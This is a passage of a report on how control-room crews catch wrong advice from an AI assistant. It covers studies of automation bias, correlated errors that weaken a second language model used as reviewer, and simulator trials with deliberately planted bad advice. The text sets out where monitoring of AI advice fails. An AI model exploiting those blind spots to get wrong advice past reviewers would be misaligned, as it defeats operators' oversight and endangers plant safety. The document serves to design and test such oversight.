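Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six small tasks to complete with an AI agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made a mistake that the built-in checks exposed in two, and made a mistake that passed those checks, called a silent defect, in two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

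Participants corrected 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the built-in checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
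| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Produced the evidence, recognised the defect and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed it in some other way | 2 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, nobody had produced evidence that could reveal the defect. But people can produce such evidence, and participants did so in 35 of the 71 tasks.

One task shows that a check can take effort without revealing an error. The agent wrote a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or running a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

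Control-room operators can also make the mistake of rechecking only the evidence behind an assistant's advice. Suppose an assistant diagnoses a burst tube from a steam-line radiation monitor. An operator who reads that monitor again will confirm the number and feel reassured, without having tested the diagnosis. The level in the building sump is a much better check, because it could contradict the diagnosis.

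Participants corrected 28 per cent of silent defects in the first three tasks. After the researchers showed them how those solutions had performed, they corrected 51 per cent in the second half. They were no more likely to check than before, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than feedback. Participants' confidence barely changed, so it did not indicate who had improved.

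A visible failure may also make people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught half of the silent defects that immediately followed a visible one (12 of 24), but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in that second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues rightly treat the result as tentative. It is still what we would expect if one good result is enough to restore trust.

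Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI. Advanced programmers corrected 57 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who didn't. By analogy, a supervisor's knowledge of the plant should matter more than their familiarity with the software.

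The results also vary a lot with the defect. Participants caught 75 per cent of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8 per cent in another task. A single catch rate for a crew would hide similar variation.

### What a good check costs in time

Participants in the coding study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra five minutes included time spent fixing the defect as well as checking for it. Participants also spent more of their time not typing when they recognised the defect, probably because they were reading and thinking. An operator who pauses for a minute may therefore be checking more carefully than one who is clicking through screens.

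These participants had no deadline and handed in each task when they were satisfied, so the study shows how long good checking took when people had time, not how well they would check in a hurry. In separate interviews before the main study, AI users said they checked less when rushed. The crew in the invented 20-minute incident had only 1 minute to spare, so they could not have spent five more minutes checking.

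*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment that comes closer to a live incident. Physicians interview a simulated patient by voice while an AI assistant helps with the diagnosis. The patient answers only what the physician asks, so the physician may find evidence against a wrong suggestion only by thinking to ask for it. The researchers expected the assistant to improve accuracy overall, but also to make physicians more likely to submit a wrong diagnosis that it had suggested. A plant simulator could easily copy this arrangement, because operators also have to look at most instruments to get their readings.

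### How far this applies to a control-room crew

Neither 39 per cent nor any other figure from these experiments is a reliable estimate of how often a nuclear crew would catch wrong advice, because such a crew has protections that most of the participants lacked. The programmers' main problem was choosing the right check, and an emergency procedure specifies many of the checks for the crew. Skitka's students gave the gauges due weight when the scenario spelled out the readings, and a supervisor can achieve something similar by having an operator read an instrument aloud. Separate checks on shutdown, cooling and containment also continue regardless of the assistant's diagnosis.

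A crew can also see whether its actions work. If it isolates the wrong steam generator, the radiation and water levels will eventually fail to respond as expected. The nurses rated a past case and got no such feedback. Nuclear crews also usually have more time than a pilot with an engine fire. The licensed operators at Halden didn't show the drawbacks of automation that researchers had predicted.

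Pilots have many of the same protections, which weakens this argument. They hold licences, follow checklists, practise in simulators and can check more than one indicator. The pilots in the cockpit study had also just heard about the other five indicators. Stein finds that expertise generally reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In one experiment that Stein cites, trainee doctors reading heart traces were right 57 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent when the researchers had deliberately made the computer's interpretations wrong. Morey and colleagues are more pessimistic, and write that years of experience don't reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

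Professional crews have also failed outside the laboratory. In 2003, operators of the American Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, killing three people, after the system had classified the aircraft as threats. A later analysis, which Stein summarises, put much of the blame on training that hadn't stressed independent verification. The comparison is loose because those crews had far less time than a reactor crew would normally have, but the lesson about training probably applies to control rooms too.

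People can notice a problem and still fail to find its cause. Inside Science reports that Casner's team gave 16 pilots simple instrument failures in a simulator. The pilots were fairly good at noticing the failures but not so good at troubleshooting them, and Casner thinks training neglects how to plan an investigation. Reactor crews have procedures for much of their troubleshooting, but few are written for cases where the assistant's advice conflicts with the instrument readings.

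In one respect, wrong advice is harder to recognize in a control room than in the laboratory, because plant instruments can fail. Skitka told the students who had the aid that their gauges were always right, so any disagreement meant that the computer was wrong. A plant crew has a plausible reason to dismiss a reading that doesn't fit, and the operators at Three Mile Island explained away several. A language model could make this worse by supplying the explanation itself, such as that the sensor is "probably affected by steam", which might be true.

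I think nuclear crews are also prone to missing the evidence against wrong advice, but the figures from the programmers don't apply to them. A nuclear crew's protection depends largely on whether its procedures stay independent of the assistant. If the crew chooses the procedure from the plant's symptoms, the steps will direct it to readings that could contradict the assistant. If the assistant picks the wrong procedure and nobody checks the entry conditions, the crew will be in much the same position as the programmers, who worked hard but tested the wrong thing.

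Training can make people more likely to notice wrong advice. Stein reports that pilots benefit more from practising with automation that is deliberately made to fail than from warnings that it might, which fits with the improvement among programmers who saw their own results. Colleagues may also help, but a second student made no difference in Skitka's experiment, so a plant should test this before relying on it.

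A board operator alone on a refinery's night shift has few of these protections, so the experiments are probably a fair guide to how well that operator would catch wrong advice. They may even be too optimistic, because their participants saw wrong advice several times in one session, while the operator may not have seen any for months.

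## Arranging checks that do not depend on the assistant

A nuclear crew's main protection against wrong advice from the assistant is a procedure that doesn't depend on it. A plant can add other safeguards, such as a second person, a set of fixed rules or another AI model. Before paying for them, it should find out which mistakes they would share with the assistant and with each other.

### How a shared cause defeats several checks

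In an invented plant, the assistant gives wrong advice in 5 cases out of 100. A colleague who checks the advice misses one wrong recommendation in ten, and so does a set of software rules. If the colleague and the rules fail independently, the share of cases in which wrong advice gets past both is:

0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000

Now suppose that one of the assistant's five errors comes from a drifting sensor, and that the colleague and the rules rely on the same sensor. Neither will catch that error, so the share becomes:

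0.01 + (0.04 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.0104, or 104 in 10,000

That is about 21 times as many. Another check on the same sensor would barely help, reducing the figure only to about 100. A check that uses a different instrument and catches nine in ten errors, including those from the drifting sensor, would reduce it to about 10.

Human reliability specialists face the same problem when they estimate how often two human errors will happen together. THERP, a long-established method, has five levels of dependence between one error and the next, as Yang and Park explain in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. The table applies THERP's equations to two errors that each have a 1 per cent chance of happening on their own. A related method, *SPAR-H*, uses 1 per cent as its starting probability of a wrong diagnosis.

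| Dependence | Chance of the second error after the first | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | 50% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Even low dependence makes a double error about six times as likely as it would be under independence. The equations behind this estimate are rough, and Yang and Park are revising them with experimental data.

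Under the NRC's guidance, analysts first look for relationships that could link two human failures, then decide whether the failures are independent, completely dependent or something in between. A plant can assess each pair of checks on its assistant the same way.

| Two sources that agree | What they may share | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant and the radiation monitor it cites | The monitor | Read an instrument that measures something else |
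| The assistant and a second AI agent | The language model underneath | Give one of the jobs to fixed rules or a person |
| The supervisor and a colleague | The summary both have read | Ask the colleague for readings before showing the summary |
| The assistant and a digital twin | Sensor data and assumed valve positions | Have a field operator look at the valve |
| The assistant's screen and the normal display | The data feed | Keep a display wired directly to the instrument |

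### Diagnosing before reading the advice

The easiest safeguard is for the crew to state its own diagnosis before opening the assistant's summary, as Hildebrandt recommends. The software could enforce this by withholding its advice until an operator has entered a likely cause and a reading that supports it. Stein would require a similar step from nuclear safety reviewers, but only for findings that matter for safety, because it takes time.

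The evidence for showing operators the readings as well as the AI's conclusion is encouraging but indirect. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* tested people making a high-stakes decision with an AI recommender. Those who received the information the AI used had better situation awareness, performed better and relied on the AI less when it was wrong. However, showing operators the readings doesn't protect them from a false reading, which would mislead both them and the AI.

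People can also trust their own diagnosis too much. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested having people work through a problem in steps alongside an AI. This could reduce over-reliance on the AI, but people who made a mistake in one of the steps sometimes rejected good advice. The crew at Three Mile Island, working without any AI, stuck to their own wrong diagnosis for more than two hours. An operator who states a diagnosis should therefore also name a reading that would disprove it.

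Diagnosing first can also add to the crew's workload. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. In the invented 20-minute incident, though, diagnosing first takes no extra time, because the crew already had to reserve 4 minutes for its own diagnosis. Using those minutes at the start still leaves time for five checks.

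### A second person with different instruments

Stein warns that teams responded no better than individuals to irregularities that automation failed to flag. Stein attributes this finding to a paper on accountability, but the experiment comparing teams with individuals is in Skitka's NASA report and in a journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000).

Of the 144 students in that experiment, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch for events and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the computer aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure.

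If two people each miss 31 per cent of events independently, both should miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. The experiment was large enough to detect a gain of that size, but a small gain could easily have gone undetected.

However, the two students were hardly independent, because they watched the same screen and received the same announcements from the same aid. Skitka also points to earlier research on "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort in a group. In one study, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. So the two-student result is good evidence against having a colleague watch the supervisor's screen, but it doesn't show whether a colleague with different instruments would help.

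When asking a colleague to check a reading, the supervisor should not reveal the answer the assistant predicts. For example, the supervisor should ask "What is the level in the building sump?" rather than "Can you confirm the sump is normal?" The colleague should read the value from the instrument and give its tag. In the cockpit experiments by Mosier and colleagues, some pilots later "remembered" cues that they would have expected but that had never appeared.

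The same experiments suggest that making someone formally responsible may not be enough. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to create that feeling by imposing accountability, performance did not change significantly, so adding a signature box would probably do little. Giving someone a separate job that nobody else is doing seems more promising, although these experiments did not test it.

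At a nuclear plant, the independent technical adviser is the natural second checker, as long as the adviser does not start from the assistant's summary. A board operator working alone can phone the shift lead or ask a field operator to read a local gauge, but either check takes time and depends on someone answering.

### Fixed rules and physics models

Ordinary software can test a recommendation against conditions that engineers have written down. It can check whether a pump is in service, whether the plant meets the procedure's entry conditions and whether the action would weaken a safety system. A physics model can calculate how the action would change pressures and temperatures over the next few minutes.

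A rule could reject any recommendation to cut back emergency water unless temperature and pressure both show that the water in the reactor is well below boiling. This rule would have been valuable at Three Mile Island, where the high level in the pressuriser misled the crew, because it relies on other measurements.

Rules respond in seconds, are not subject to fatigue, and make mistakes for different reasons than a language model does. They also let the safety claim rest on conventional systems, as Bye proposes. The main drawback is the engineering time needed to write the rules, test them and revise them whenever the plant changes. A rule that is too strict will block good advice, and crews will soon learn to override it.

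Rules cover only the situations that engineers foresaw, and they can give wrong results when their inputs are wrong. If a physics model wrongly assumes that a valve is shut, it will pass a recommendation based on the same assumption. PRO-AID and the gas-plant assistant show that fixed software can handle evidence reliably, but their published tests didn't measure how many wrong recommendations such software would stop in a control room.

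The language model must not decide which rules apply, because a wrong diagnosis could then switch off the rule that would expose it.

### A second AI model

A second AI model is easy to add, but it is not necessarily an independent reviewer. Nuclear AI Wiki treats a base model shared by several agents as a common cause of failure, for the same reason engineers avoid using identical equipment for every safety system. Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect.

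In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to choose the better of two answers, then compared the models' mistakes. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one set of questions, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

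If two models are each wrong 8 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.64 per cent of cases, and the second will catch more than nine in ten of the first one's mistakes. If they are wrong together 7.7 times as often, in about 4.9 per cent of cases, the second will catch only about four in ten.

Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of judges:

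Effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between errors]

The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56, so the formula counts them as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they count as about 3.5. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how often the majority is right.

Pairing a leading model with a small one reduces the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A small model used as a reviewer would object to roughly a third of good recommendations, and a crew would not tolerate that for long.

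Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. One model from Google and another from the company Writer agreed on over 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A plant that buys from two suppliers should therefore ask both which base model they use.

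A different type of AI may not provide an independent check. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a "decision model", another kind of AI judge. Some of those errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters who set the standard.

None of these tests involved plant faults, where the correlation could be higher or lower. Until a plant has measured the correlation for such faults, agreement between two models should count for little. Disagreement is more useful because it gives the crew a reason to look at the instruments. A second model is probably most useful with a narrower job than general review, such as searching for readings that contradict the diagnosis.

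### Keeping advice apart from qualified instruments

An operator has to know at a glance whether a number comes from a qualified instrument or from the assistant. Nuclear AI Wiki recommends making advisory displays visibly different from safety instruments. A plant could put advice on a separate screen with its own background colour. A link in the assistant's summary should open the instrument's normal display, because a reading copied into the advice panel may be old or wrong.

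Bainbridge cites a similar 1977 suggestion to wire the main process information directly to displays and use software for the detail. Operators who have practised only with computer displays may struggle if those displays fail in an emergency.

Separate displays take up space, make operators look back and forth, and don't guarantee that anyone will check them. In the nursing experiment, the vital signs were plainly visible, but a confident prediction still misled people. The crew's routine therefore has to include the independent check that separate displays make possible.

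### Bainbridge's argument about skill

All these safeguards need someone who can still understand the plant without the assistant. Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation tends to erode that ability.

Designers automate the tasks they can, and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires a feel for the controls and the ability to diagnose a fault, and both fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while one who is out of practice may make it swing back and forth. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than they would in normal operation.

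Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do that.

Monitoring is no easier. People can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, checking those decisions as they happen is what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task", and the operator can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

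The argument applies only partly to an AI assistant, because the operators still run the plant and so keep some of their manual skill. Their diagnostic skill is more at risk. Bainbridge writes that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than if they had worked out the steps themselves, and get no practice in thinking. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reports that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations.

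The licensed operators at Halden did not show the expected drawbacks of automation, but Bainbridge had already given a reason to be cautious about such results. The first people to monitor an automated plant still have the skills they gained by running it manually, and their successors won't. A plant's early years with an assistant may therefore look safer than its later ones.

### Practice, failures in training and deliberate bad advice

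Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to have operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or on a simulator if that is impractical. A crew with an AI assistant can easily apply this by switching it off and diagnosing a minor upset without it. Stein recommends similar exercises for safety reviewers, and adds that the underlying data and older tools must remain available.

Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argues that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Bainbridge also points out that it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions do not cover a situation.

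Crews can also train with an assistant that fails. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom was excluded. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. They had to click to see each reading, so the researchers could count the readings they checked.

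All the students heard that the aid could fail, and for half of them it also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the test that followed, it missed two faults and misdiagnosed the last fault.

| Error in the test | Warned only | Also saw the aid miss faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

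Students who had only received a warning apparently needed just one missed fault during the test to learn that the aid could miss faults. But learning this did not make either group more suspicious of the aid's diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, by contrast, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the plant more closely when the aid reported no fault. Training therefore has to include both missed faults and wrong diagnoses.

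Checking more readings seemed to help. Students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who accepted it. But about a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at every reading needed to prove it wrong. Students needed practice in interpreting the readings as well as a reminder to look at them.

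Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts and teams too. This is compatible with Bahner and colleagues' results if "prevent" means "eliminate". Training can make some errors much rarer, but a plant shouldn't remove other safeguards because its crew is trained.

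Mixing good and bad advice, as Bye suggests, would in effect extend this training to everyday work. A reasonable argument for doing so is that people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common.

During an incident, though, planting errors would be dangerous. The supervisor in the signal-detection example would accept more than half of them even if one recommendation in ten was wrong, so the software would have to withdraw each planted error before anyone acted on it.

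The crew would also lose trust in the assistant. Bainbridge warned in 1983 against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures have an especially strong effect on the people who use it. After a few planted errors, a crew might well ignore a correct warning. Deliberate bad advice belongs on the simulator, where a wrong decision does no harm and an instructor can explain it afterwards.

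### A procedure for receiving a recommendation

The following proposed procedure combines these safeguards for a control-room crew. A plant should try it on a simulator before using it.

1. With the assistant's summary closed, the crew confirms the automatic safety actions and starts the written procedure.
2. An operator states the likely cause, a reading that supports it and a reading that would disprove it. "Don't know yet" is an acceptable answer.
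3. The supervisor opens the summary and tells the crew only the recommended action and its deadline. Software rules have already rejected any action that the plant forbids.
4. The supervisor asks a colleague who has not seen the summary for the readings on the plant's list for that action. At least one comes from an instrument that the assistant did not cite.
5. If the readings fit the recommendation and the crew's own diagnosis agrees with it, the supervisor may accept. If the diagnoses differ, the crew looks for a reading that would separate them. A vote would be pointless, because the assistant and half the crew may be relying on the same sensor.
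6. If the crew can't settle the question in time, it takes a holding action that the plant has approved in advance, or continues with the written procedure.
7. The supervisor says "accept" or "reject" aloud and gives the reason in one sentence.
8. After any action, an operator checks that the plant has responded, using a physical measurement such as flow or temperature. If it hasn't, the crew treats the diagnosis as open again.

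A board operator working alone can do the second step by writing one line and can do the fourth by phone. If nobody answers in time, the operator should accept only actions that are easy to reverse.

The crew should set the assistant aside for the rest of the incident if a reading it cites doesn't match the instrument, its data have stopped updating, it changes its diagnosis when nothing in the plant has changed, or nobody has time to check its advice. This means closing its display and carrying on with the procedure, so that nobody keeps glancing at it for reassurance.

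Anyone on the crew, including the technical adviser and the most junior operator, should be able to set the assistant aside without having to prove that it is wrong. Only the supervisor should be able to restore it, and only after someone has explained the problem. The rule deliberately makes the assistant easier to set aside than to restore, because a nuclear crew that sets aside a good assistant still has a validated procedure, while a crew that keeps a bad one may act on its advice. A process plant with sparse procedures loses more when a good assistant is set aside, so engineers should write down beforehand what the operator will do without it.

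Managers have to back the people who use this rule. Stein notes that formal requirements for independent review won't work if people who disagree with the AI face schedule pressure or damage to their reputations. The plant should also record each case, because crews may reject a system for reasons other than its mistakes. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

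## Testing crew and assistant together, and satisfying a regulator

The eight-step procedure above remains a proposal until crews have tested it on a simulator, including in runs where the assistant gives them wrong advice. A nuclear plant can base this trial on integrated system validation, which tests a control room's equipment, software, procedures and people together. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) set out the method for the NRC, whose reviewers now use a 2012 guide, NUREG-0711. The NRC expects such a test whenever a modification may change operators' tasks or workload by more than a minor amount, and software that recommends actions in an emergency probably qualifies.

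### Choosing the scenarios and the errors

This invented trial fits into a year of simulator training for eight crews:

| Type of run | Runs per crew | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 4 | How the crew does by itself |
| Assistant gives correct advice | 10 | The benefit, and how often the crew rejects good advice |
| Assistant gives wrong advice | 2 | How often the crew catches the error |

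For each fault on which the assistant gives wrong advice, some crews should face the fault without the assistant, but no crew should face it twice. With four such faults, crews 1 to 4 could face the first two with wrong advice and the other two without the assistant, while crews 5 to 8 do the opposite. The NRC prefers this kind of balancing to random assignment, which evens out differences only when there are many crews.

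The assistant is wrong in one assisted run out of six. That is probably more often than it would be wrong at the plant, so crews are likely to catch a larger share of its errors in the trial than they would there.

NUREG-0711 warns against choosing too many textbook accidents or scenarios that everyone expects to end well. It calls for failed instruments, lost displays, sudden jumps in workload and tasks that no procedure fully covers. In one example that is very well suited to testing an assistant, a steam generator tube bursts while the radiation monitors on the steam side are out of order. The main sign of a burst tube is missing, and the small changes in pressure and level could have other causes. An assistant that relies on those monitors may well name the wrong cause without anyone scripting the mistake.

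The best errors to plant are ones the assistant has actually made. Engineers can run it on recordings of past simulator sessions, collect its wrong answers and replay them to crews. Replaying also gives every crew the same words, which a live language model would not. If a crew asks a follow-up question, the reply has to be scripted too, just as testers following NUREG-0711 script what a field operator says on the phone.

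In at least one wrong-advice trial, the assistant should give no advice and report nothing unusual while a leak develops, so the crew has to find the leak from the instruments.

### Recruiting crews and keeping the surprise

Participants should be licensed operators, since trainers and engineers know the plant differently. The NRC would exclude crews chosen for their skill and anyone who helped design the system or took part in earlier tests. The people who run the trial should also have had no part in the design. Crews need to practise with the assistant, on scenarios other than those in the test, until their performance stops improving.

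Licensed crews are scarce. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*, one crew took part in studies at the Halden simulator in 2022 and seven did in 2023. Another three supplied data from training simulators at their own plants.

Before crews agree to take part, testers should tell them that the assistant can be wrong, as it can at the plant, but not when or how often it will be. The NRC points out that testers can influence a crew through subtle cues, so the instructor in the room should ideally not know which runs contain wrong advice. Crews may also try harder because someone is watching, which is another reason to treat a good result as slightly optimistic.

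Keeping deliberate errors secret conflicts with training, because a crew that has just followed bad advice needs to learn from it. The instructor can explain right away what was wrong with the plant, but wait until the last crew has finished to explain that the error was deliberate.

### What to measure

The NRC separates pass/fail measures, which decide whether the design is acceptable, from diagnostic ones, which help to explain the result. For an assistant, they could look like this:

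| Measure | How to record it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The crew rejects the advice and names a reading or record that contradicts it | Pass/fail |
| Time to detect | From when the contrary evidence is first available until the crew rejects the advice | Pass/fail |
| Plant outcome | Simulator data, such as the lowest water level in the reactor | Pass/fail |
| Good advice rejected | Count in the correct-advice runs | Diagnostic |
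| Time spent on evidence | Display logs, video and eye tracking | Diagnostic |
| Situation awareness | Short questions during the run | Diagnostic |
| Workload | Questionnaire and physiological signals | Diagnostic |

A crew can reach a safe outcome by luck, for instance by being too busy to read the advice. Evaluators should count that as a good plant outcome but not as a detection. For errors of omission, detection means finding the fault that the assistant failed to report.

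The time a crew spends on evidence is only a diagnostic measure, because more time isn't always better. A crew could spend five minutes rereading the same monitor that misled the assistant.

Each measure needs a limit before the trial starts. NUREG-0711 allows four bases for that limit: an engineering requirement, an existing control room that everyone accepts, a range of earlier control rooms, or expert judgement. For detection time, the time window provides an engineering requirement. Nobody has one for the share of wrong advice a crew must catch, so the natural standard is the same plant without the assistant. If crews handle a fault safely alone but fail when the assistant misdiagnoses it, the assistant has made the plant less safe for that fault.

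A pilot run with people who won't be in the trial should show whether the measures work. Afterwards, someone other than the original analyst should check the analysis. The plant has to resolve any pass/fail problem before it accepts the design.

### The NRC's own simulator research

Since 2012 the NRC has been building up a research programme, the Human Performance Test Facility, with simulators at its headquarters and at the University of Central Florida. Licensed crews are scarce, so it also tests novices and former operators. The novices get panels with 43 per cent fewer controls, and a former licensed operator plays the senior operator so that every run follows a similar course. On simple rule-following tasks, the novices' workload was similar to that of operators.

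Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report two experiments with emergency procedures in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*. In one, they compared automation that waits for consent with automation that acts unless the operator objects. The second kind sped up some responses, but it didn't consistently reduce workload, and for simpler tasks it sometimes increased time pressure. People who expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload and more variable performance. Brain and heart signals showed effects that didn't show up in the questionnaires, which is a good reason to use both in a trial.

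The programme's method would be useful for comparing two summary layouts cheaply before licensed crews see either. It can't replace those crews in trials where the assistant gives wrong advice. The programme tested novices on spotting a change, checking a value and operating a control, but judging a diagnosis requires plant knowledge that novices don't have.

### GONUKE and its adaptation to language models

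Integrated system validation comes late in a project, when changes are expensive. Idaho National Laboratory's GONUKE (Guideline for Operational Nuclear Usability and Knowledge Elicitation) also includes evaluations before and after it. The guideline covers four phases, from planning to operation. In each phase, a plant can have experts compare the design with a standard, have users try it, or collect what experienced operators know. Integrated system validation is one of the twelve resulting kinds of evaluation.

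*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) adapts this grid to language models. The phases become data, development, deployment and monitoring. Benchmarking, which compares a model with earlier versions or competitors, replaces the collection of operators' knowledge. Each box has one automated evaluation and one human evaluation, giving 24 in all.

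Three of the boxes matter most for a control-room assistant:

| Phase and type | Question | What a plant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, validation | Does the system work for users in actual tasks? | Wrong-advice trials with crews |
| Deployment, benchmarking | How does it compare with earlier releases? | Replay the same incidents after each update |
| Monitoring, validation | Does it still work for users? | Repeat a few wrong-advice trials every year |

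The human half of the grid is its most valuable feature. Idaho researchers evaluated small language models that search NRC documents and found that a model could score well on automated tests but still have shortcomings when people used it. Boring and colleagues also want experts to look for "invisible failures", in which a plausible answer hides a gap in the model's knowledge.

GAINE is a list of questions, so a plant still has to choose its own measures and how many crews to test. Its two worked examples, document search and old reactor records, bear little resemblance to handling an incident. Its term "human-in-the-loop" can also mislead, because it means that people help evaluate the model. A model could pass every such evaluation and still be used in the control room without a human approval step.

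Boring and colleagues would allow fewer evaluations after a minor update, which is reasonable for a document search tool. But even a small update to a control-room assistant may replace familiar errors with new ones that crews haven't learned to catch, so it is worth repeating a few trials in which the assistant gives wrong advice.

### What a small trial can prove

Suppose every crew catches every planted error. The true miss rate could still be well above zero, because a crew that misses some errors can have a lucky run. The highest miss rate that is compatible with n independent trials and no misses, at 95 per cent confidence, comes from:

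(1 − miss rate)ⁿ = 0.05

| Trials without a miss | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The invented trial, with 16 wrong-advice runs, falls in the second row. One miss in 60 trials would raise the limit from 5 to about 8 per cent.

These figures assume independent trials, but repeated trials with one crew are not independent, because a crew with a careful supervisor will probably catch most errors and one with a trusting supervisor will miss several. The formula that earlier reduced ten AI judges to an effective 3.5 also applies to crews. If ten crews face six wrong-advice trials each, and results within a crew have a correlation of 0.3, each crew counts as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 2.4 independent trials. The 60 trials are then worth about 24, and the miss rate could be as high as 12 per cent. If nobody misses anything, the plant cannot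 estimate the correlation from the data, so it has to assume a value and defend it.

Crews also become suspicious once they have caught a planted error, so each crew's first wrong-advice trial is the most realistic. The plant should report the results of those first trials separately. Sixty first trials would need 60 crews, and testing that many would take more than eight years at Halden's 2023 rate.

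Small trials are much better at exposing a bad design. If four of eight crews miss the error, the true miss rate is at least about 19 per cent, with the same confidence, which is high enough to show a problem without testing more crews.

They can also reveal large differences between working with and without the assistant. If all eight crews recover faster with it, chance would produce that result less than 1 per cent of the time. If only seven do, the figure is 7 per cent, which most researchers wouldn't accept as significant. Comparing separate groups is harder. In a study on the NRC's website, eight crews from the Loviisa plant in Finland ran accident scenarios, four in a conventional plant setting and four in an advanced one. With groups that small, a standard test that ranks the crews finds a significant difference only if every crew in one group beats every crew in the other.

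NUREG-0711 sets no minimum number of crews. Under it, the plant should document its statistical and logical reasons for accepting the design, and allow for performance varying more in practice than in the test. Specialists are still debating how much evidence is enough, and one workshop paper in NEA (2021) is titled "What do we mean by reasonable confidence".

### Combining the assistant's errors with the crew's

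If the assistant is wrong in 6 per cent of its answers and the crew misses 20 per cent of those errors, the share that gets through is:

0.06 × 0.20 = 0.012, or 1.2 per cent

The calculation is reliable only if the 20 per cent miss rate comes from the kinds of error the assistant really makes. Suppose the assistant makes six errors in 100 answers. Five are fairly obvious, and the crew misses 4 per cent of those, but the sixth is subtle and the crew always misses it. The average miss rate is 20 per cent, so 1.2 per cent of answers contain an error that the crew misses. A trial using only obvious errors would give a miss rate of 4 per cent and an estimate of 0.24 per cent, a fifth of the true figure.

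A combined rate of one in a million would require a miss rate of 1 in 60,000. Nobody could demonstrate that miss rate, because it would take about 180,000 trials without a miss.

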